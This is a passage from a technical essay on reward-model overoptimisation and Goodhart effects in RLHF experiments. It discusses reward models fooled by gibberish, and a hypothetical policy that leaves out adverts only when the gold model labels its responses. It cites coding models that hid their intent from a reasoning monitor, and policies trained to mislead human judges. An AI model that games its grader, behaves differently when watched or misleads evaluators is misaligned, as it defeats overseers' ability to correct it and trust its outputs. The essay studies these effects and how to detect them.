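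In the non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects among existing states, which worsens a regressional effect or produces an extremal one. For example, a hunter might collect the bounty by killing wild cobras in a remote forest, where they threatened nobody. Each dead cobra would then be weaker evidence of improved public safety.

### A narrow and a wide reading

Whether an ordinary reinforcement learning run can have an adversarial effect depends on what counts as an agent with its own goal. Gao and colleagues interpret adversarial Goodhart narrowly, as the policy actively manipulating the proxy. They thought their models were too weak to do this.

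The formula for cobra effects can also be read much more broadly. A policy trained on the proxy score effectively has M_R as its goal, and the formula allows the original goal to be zero. Training makes responses with high proxy error more common, as in the non-causal cobra effect. If the policy learns to pad its answers, the normal cobra effect fits better. Either way, every reinforcement learning run would count as adversarial, including all those from 2022, but best-of-n would not, because it doesn't reward the policy.

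The wide reading is easy to apply because the experimenter only has to know how training worked, not what the policy represents internally. But it makes the label almost useless for diagnosis. Padding and unfamiliar text would both count as adversarial effects, even though they need different remedies and already have their own names.

The narrow reading reserves "adversarial" for a distinct problem. If an agent works against the proxy, collecting more labels may not help, because the agent can adapt to the new proxy or influence the labels. But "actively manipulates" is vague, and an experimenter can't easily observe manipulation. Capability alone is also a poor test. The agent in the Campbell model only has to sort states by a product, which a weak model might manage, and a very capable model without a separate goal would have no reason to do so.

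A more practical criterion is whether the agent's original goal in the cobra formula is zero. If it is, the proxy score accounts for everything the policy learned in training, and the other three effects are enough to describe the result. Otherwise, some of the policy's behaviour serves another goal, and the experimenter has to consider an adversarial effect.

### Adversarial inputs

Machine learning researchers also call an input "adversarial" when someone has searched for it to fool a model. Such inputs don't necessarily involve adversarial Goodhart.

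In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to search for nonsense that reward models would score highly. Their main target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. A language model wrote a response, and a fixed scrambling of its vocabulary then replaced nearly every token (word fragment) with another. The reward model scored the gibberish, and that score was the only training signal.

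| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Scrambled text before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Scrambled text after training | 43.78 | 100% |

Random tokens scored low, so this reward model doesn't simply overrate unfamiliar text. The search had to find particular patterns, and those patterns could be fragile. In a second version of the attack, which scrambled the text differently, cutting responses from 2,048 tokens to 1,792 lowered the average score from above 30 points to about 7.

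The search optimized only the score, so the effect is extremal. The reward model's scores are a reasonable guide to quality for ordinary text, but not for the kind of text the search reached. The researchers did intend to fool the reward model, but the policy they trained had no separate aim that the gibberish served.

The same text could contribute to adversarial Goodhart if an agent used it to pursue its own goal. For example, someone might submit gibberish to win a writing contest that the reward model scores. The experimenter therefore can't classify the effect from the text alone.

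If the gold model also overrates the gibberish, comparing scores won't reveal the problem, so the experimenter should read some of the highest-scoring responses too.

### What a setup would need

For an adversarial effect of the narrow kind, a gold reward model experiment would need three things.

- **A goal other than the proxy score.** The experimenter could train one into the initial policy, such as promoting a particular brand. Reinforcement learning tends to remove behaviour that lowers the proxy score, so the goal is most likely to survive where pursuing it costs few points.
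- **Knowledge of how the score is used.** The agent in the Campbell model chooses its metric after seeing the regulator's. A policy could learn about the proxy from its prompt or from documents in its training data.
- **A channel of influence.** A policy always influences which responses are available for selection, and the Campbell agent needs nothing more. Retraining adds another channel, because the policy's responses become training data for the next proxy.

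Wolf and colleagues opened this second channel by retraining their proxies over four rounds, and the new labels improved the results. They gave their policy no separate goal. Their gold model labelled every comparison, so the policy could affect which responses appeared in the training data but not how they were labelled.

Even that limited influence could be enough. Suppose the gold model deducts one point from any response that advertises a certain brand, and the policy's own goal is to advertise it. The next proxy can learn about the deduction only from comparisons in which exactly one response contains the advert. The number of these depends on how often the policy advertises while the experimenter is collecting comparisons:

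| Share of responses with the advert | Informative comparisons out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 500 |
| 1% | About 20 |
| 0.1% | About 2 |
| 0% | 0 |

If the policy leaves out the advert whenever the gold model will label its responses, the next proxy gets no evidence against adverts. The policy can then advertise in later responses with little or no loss of proxy score, while each advert takes a point off the gold score. The proxy's error is model insufficiency, caused by the policy leaving the proxy with too few observations.

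Three control runs would show whether the policy had really done this:

| Change to the experiment | Expected result if the effect is adversarial |
|---|---|
| Use a policy without the advertising goal | The policy doesn't hold back adverts for later |
| Hide which responses the gold model will label | The policy can't hold back adverts selectively |
| Take the comparisons from another policy that often advertises | The next proxy learns to penalise adverts |

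The second control also helps distinguish a goal from a habit. If a policy advertises at the same rate whether or not the gold model will label its responses, it may just have learned to write that way. If it advertises only when the gold model won't label them, it is adjusting its behaviour to how the experimenter uses the score.

Retraining can change what a policy does even if the policy has no separate goal. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses "co-adaptation" for the cycle in which developers improve an evaluator and the policy adapts to the improved version. It cites an experiment in which developers trained coding models against a monitor that read the models' reasoning. The models learned to hide their intent while they continued to exploit the environment. Reward alone could explain this seemingly adversarial behavior, because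 hiding the intent raised the reward.

### Policy size and the argument from weakness

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one overoptimised neither sooner nor more severely, whether the proxy had 12 million parameters or 3 billion. Sooner or more severe overoptimisation might be expected if larger policies were better at manipulating proxies. The larger policy also started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation.

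The team had thought the larger policy might peak substantially earlier. One explanation they suggest is that reinforcement learning against a reward model works like Bayesian inference, with the initial policy as the prior. A larger policy would then have a more accurate model of the human demonstrations it learned from, but wouldn't put more optimization pressure on the proxy.

We can learn little about adversarial effects from this result. The experimenters tested only two policy sizes, a factor of five apart, so they couldn't tell a flat trend from one that changes at a larger size, a limitation they acknowledge. They also think adversarial Goodhart might appear abruptly and break the trends they measured. Neither policy had a known goal besides the proxy score, so a much larger policy might have produced the same result for that reason alone.

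Gao and colleagues were probably right to rule out an adversarial effect in their 2022 experiment, but a better reason than the models' weakness is that the models had no separate goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly, without special prompting, about what their grader will reward, so weakness is no longer a sufficient reason in general.

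Such reasoning could give a model the knowledge that an adversarial effect requires, but it doesn't show that the model has a separate goal. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both seeking a grader's approval for its own sake and seeking it to protect some other objective, for instance by avoiding modification.

Their method could still help someone who uses a recent model as the policy. They fine-tune two copies of a model on synthetic documents about its grader. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain coding style and another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite style. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. They then measure how much more often the first copy uses the style than the second. Including an authority that disagrees with the grader helps rule out the possibility that the model just copies whichever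 style the documents mention most favourably.

In a gold reward model experiment, one set of documents could describe the proxy as rewarding bulleted lists and the other as penalising them. If the copy given the first set used many more lists, the policy's beliefs about the proxy would be affecting what it wrote. The experimenter would still have to test whether the policy had a goal besides the proxy score, for example with the advertising design. If both copies used lists about equally often, an adversarial effect would be less likely, although the documents might have failed to change the policy's beliefs.

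## Check what changes when people give the labels

The policy in the advertising example couldn't change the gold model's labels. When people give the labels, a policy can write responses that lead them to prefer the worse response. An experiment with a gold reward model can't show this, because it treats every gold score as correct.

### Three gaps between the proxy and what people want

In the online discussion of the 2022 paper, Gao, posting as leogao, listed three levels of proxy in reinforcement learning from human feedback:

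- **Training to test.** The reward model is less valid on responses unlike those it learned from.
- **Data to reward model.** The reward model doesn't capture its training labels perfectly.
- **Intent to data.** The labels don't always reflect what people want, because some responses only look good to the person judging them.

A gold reward model experiment includes the first two gaps, but its design removes the third. The post that opened the discussion suggests that this third gap plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI system a training objective that matches what people want.

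For a given response, let f be the proxy score and g the gold score. Let ℓ be the score that human labellers would give it on average, and h its value by the standard of what people want. With all four on one scale:

f − h = (f − g) + (g − ℓ) + (ℓ − h)

The experiment measures only f − g. The next term, g − ℓ, is the gold model's error in imitating people, and the last, ℓ − h, is the intent-to-data gap. People can provide ℓ by judging the responses, but estimating h takes a more careful check than ordinary labelling.

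### What a fallible judge makes possible

A judge's impression of an answer lies between the truth and the label, which allows the intermediary form of causal Goodhart.

Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and a judge approves all of those plus 20% of the wrong ones, so the approval rate is 60%. If the policy learns to add confident detail that gets 80% of its wrong answers approved, the approval rate rises to 90%, even though no more of its answers are correct. A gold model trained to imitate this judge would give steadily higher scores, and the experiment would show no overoptimisation.

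A judge's competence can also end at some level of difficulty, which is a regime change. Take a judge who approves every correct program. The judge can follow simple programs and approves only 10% of the wrong ones, but approves 70% of the wrong ones when the code is too tangled to follow. If the policy gets 60% of simple programs and 40% of tangled ones right, the approval rates are:

| Kind of program | Correct | Approved |
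|---|---|---|
| Simple | 60% | 64% |
| Tangled | 40% | 82% |

Optimising for approval makes the policy write more tangled code, which raises approval by 18 points and lowers correctness by 20. Labels on simple programs can't reveal the problem, and labels from the same judge on tangled programs don't help, because the proxy learns from them to reward tangled code.

A policy with its own goal could use the same weaknesses to influence its training. In the advertising example, it could write adverts so appealing that human judges prefer the responses containing them, and the next proxy would learn to reward adverts. A policy without a separate goal can also mislead judges, but that effect is not adversarial.

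*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) summarises earlier findings that human raters and reward models are both biased towards lists, bold text, links, emojis and responses that match the user's views. A gold model trained on such ratings may learn the same biases, and the experiment would then count the favoured features as quality.

### Summaries optimised too far

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, measured overoptimisation with human judges two years before the synthetic experiment. They trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then used reinforcement learning with a range of KL penalties to optimise policies against it to different degrees. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the ones the original posters had written.

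Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' preference for them fell increasingly far below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The rise and fall therefore also occurs when people, rather than a gold model, judge the results.

The experiment doesn't identify the cause of the fall. The team point out that their reward model had limited capacity and learned from few comparisons of a narrow range of summaries. Any of these could cause model insufficiency, but the results can't separate their effects because every policy in this test was trained against the same version of the reward model.

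The team found one specific error in their reward models. They asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited versions. It did 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. But when the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The reward model was more biased towards length than the labellers were, though this may not be what made the summaries worse.

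Stiennon and colleagues also tried to keep the gap between their intent and the labelled data small. In an earlier project, labellers had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. This time the team trained the labellers closely and monitored their work. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of a subset of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. This is good evidence that the labels reflected the researchers' judgement overall, but agreement could still be lower on heavily optimised summaries.

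### Human and simulated labels side by side

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes a simulator in which language models stand in for human labellers. The paper trained policies to follow instructions using labels from three sources, and evaluated each policy with the same kind of judge that labelled its training data. The table gives each source's variability, which is the average error of a new label against a majority vote of three.

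| Source of labels | Variability | Did the win rate eventually fall? |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators with added label noise | 0.43 | Yes |
| A single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |

The GPT-4 prompt agreed with people more often than the simulated annotators did, but it did not reproduce the decline seen with human labels. The team suggest that inconsistent labels make the proxy worse. If so, a gold reward model experiment with hard labels may put the peak too late, because its labels are more consistent than people's. Coste and colleagues also had trouble producing overoptimisation until they flipped some labels.

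In this comparison, the evaluator changed along with the training labels, so the absence of a decline under GPT-4 could come from a better proxy or from an evaluator that overrated the optimised responses. The experiment also doesn't measure the intent-to-data gap, because it treats the human judgements as correct.

### Approval without correctness

Measuring that gap requires tasks whose answers researchers can check independently. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. (This is a different team from the Wen and colleagues who compared reward models' accuracy.) In one, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve problems that had 34 tests each on average.

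The team recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. They evaluated 250 questions per task before and after reinforcement learning. For the question task, the team used two reward models, a general one trained on people's preferences between chatbots and a specific one trained on human judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the team rewarded passing the two easiest tests, to imitate how people check code.

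| Setting | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any setting. To compare wrong answers fairly, the team used only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

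An intermediary effect would explain why people approved wrong answers more often. For example, the trained policy invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. But selection alone could have a similar result, since best-of-n could pick the most convincing of the wrong answers the initial policy already writes. To tell these apart, an experimenter could compare the trained policy with best-of-n at the same proxy score, or delete the invented evidence and ask new judges to evaluate the answers.

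The programming results also fit a regime change. After training, wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complex logic, so the judges relied more on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed all of those tests. However, Wen and colleagues used one time limit per task and didn't compare judges of different ability, so they couldn't show where the judges' competence ended. They gave the policy no separate goal, so the results aren't evidence of an adversarial effect.

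In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code. During training on the question task, it cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models didn't receive the passage. The policy therefore had little chance of raising its reward by being right more often, but it could still become more persuasive.

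Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, using full passages and a newer language model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages short again but kept the newer model, accuracy improved little, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain in the other two settings. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

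The original team replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argued that truncation is common in practice, and said they withheld the passage from the specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check long texts.

The human results still show that training can make wrong answers more convincing when a policy lacks the information to answer correctly. They are poor evidence of how often this happens when the policy could get the same reward by answering correctly.

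### The gold model on unfamiliar text

A gold model is also trained on a limited range of responses, and an optimised policy may produce responses outside that range. If the gold model overrates these responses, the experiment understates the decline in quality or misses it. If it underrates them, the gold score may fall even though people would have seen no loss of quality.

Unlike the proxy, the gold model isn't optimised against, so selection favours its errors only where the proxy tends to make the same ones. But a measure can become less valid on optimised text even if it wasn't the target. Stiennon and colleagues found this with ROUGE, a score based on word overlap with a reference summary. When they compared summaries from their supervised models, ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time. For summaries from a policy trained on human feedback, agreement was only about 50%,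 no better than chance.

*AlpacaFarm* contains a direct example with a synthetic judge. The table shows how often each judge preferred the policy's responses to those of a fixed OpenAI model.

| Policy | Simulated judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 37% | 44% |
| After reinforcement learning on simulated labels | 47% | 43% |

The simulated judge recorded a 10-point gain where people found no improvement. It scored the initial policy lower than people did and the trained policy higher, so a constant correction wouldn't have fixed the error. When the team trained a policy on human labels instead, people preferred its responses 55% of the time.

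Replacing the gold model with another language model is a weaker check than using human labels, because the two models can share a mistake that people wouldn't make. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeats a test with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, which helps show whether the result depends on one gold model.

### Why use a synthetic gold model at all

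Human labels cost the AlpacaFarm team about $300 per thousand. At that price, the 100,000 comparisons in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiment would have cost $30,000. Judging 60,000 responses to a single prompt, to measure one best-of-n curve, would have cost another $18,000 even with one label each. Without cheap labels, they could not have measured how the curves change with proxy size and the amount of data.

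A gold reward model's scores don't change over time, so an experimenter can also train another proxy months later and compare it with the first without wondering whether the judges' standards have changed.

Synthetic labels can be useful for comparing methods even when they misjudge a particular policy. AlpacaFarm ranked methods once with simulated labels and evaluation and once with human labels and evaluation. The rank correlation was 0.98, or 0.94 without the models trained elsewhere. A method that did well in simulation therefore usually did well when retrained on human labels, although the policy from the simulation was no better than its starting point.

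### Check the gold curve with a small human sample

An experimenter can keep the synthetic labels for training and use people to check the gold curve at a few points:

1. Choose five KL distances, including one near the start, one at the gold score's peak and two beyond it.
2. At each distance, pair 800 of the optimised policy's responses with the initial policy's responses to the same prompts. Ask people which is better without telling them where either came from. Give each judge a mix of distances.
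3. Collect labels on pairs in which the initial policy wrote both responses. Find the multiplier k for which the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to k times the difference in gold score, best predicts people's choices.
4. Use the same k to predict people's win rate for the optimised policy at each distance, and compare it with the actual win rate.

Step 3 is necessary because people disagree with each other, which pulls win rates towards 50%. If every optimised response is better and people recognise the better response 80% of the time, the human win rate is 80%. Comparing this directly with the gold model's 100% would wrongly suggest that the gold model had overrated the policy.

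With 800 pairs, the standard error of a win rate is about 1.8 percentage points. A gap of two or three points could be chance, but a shortfall that grows from 2 points to 12 as the distance increases would be strong evidence that the gold model overrates optimised text. At AlpacaFarm's price, the 4,000 labels for the five distances would cost about $1,200, not counting the labels for step 3. A second label on some pairs at each distance would show whether people also find the optimised responses harder to compare, which could lower the win rate even if the gold model's accuracy stayed the same.

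This measures the gold model's error relative to ordinary human labels, but those labels may be wrong too. For a smaller set of responses, the experimenter can ask experts to check every claim against sources without a time limit, or use tasks with known answers. The results beyond the gold score's peak, or late in a run without one, then suggest where the problem lies:

| Gold score | Quick human judgement | Careful check | Likely explanation |
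|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Falls | The responses are worse by every standard |
| Falls | Rises | Rises | The gold model underrates unfamiliar text |
| Rises | Falls | Falls | The gold model overrates unfamiliar text |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | The responses mislead people, and the gold model makes the same mistake |

In the last case, retraining either model on more quick judgements would probably reinforce the mistake. The experimenter would need better labels, for example from judges with more time or access to the sources.
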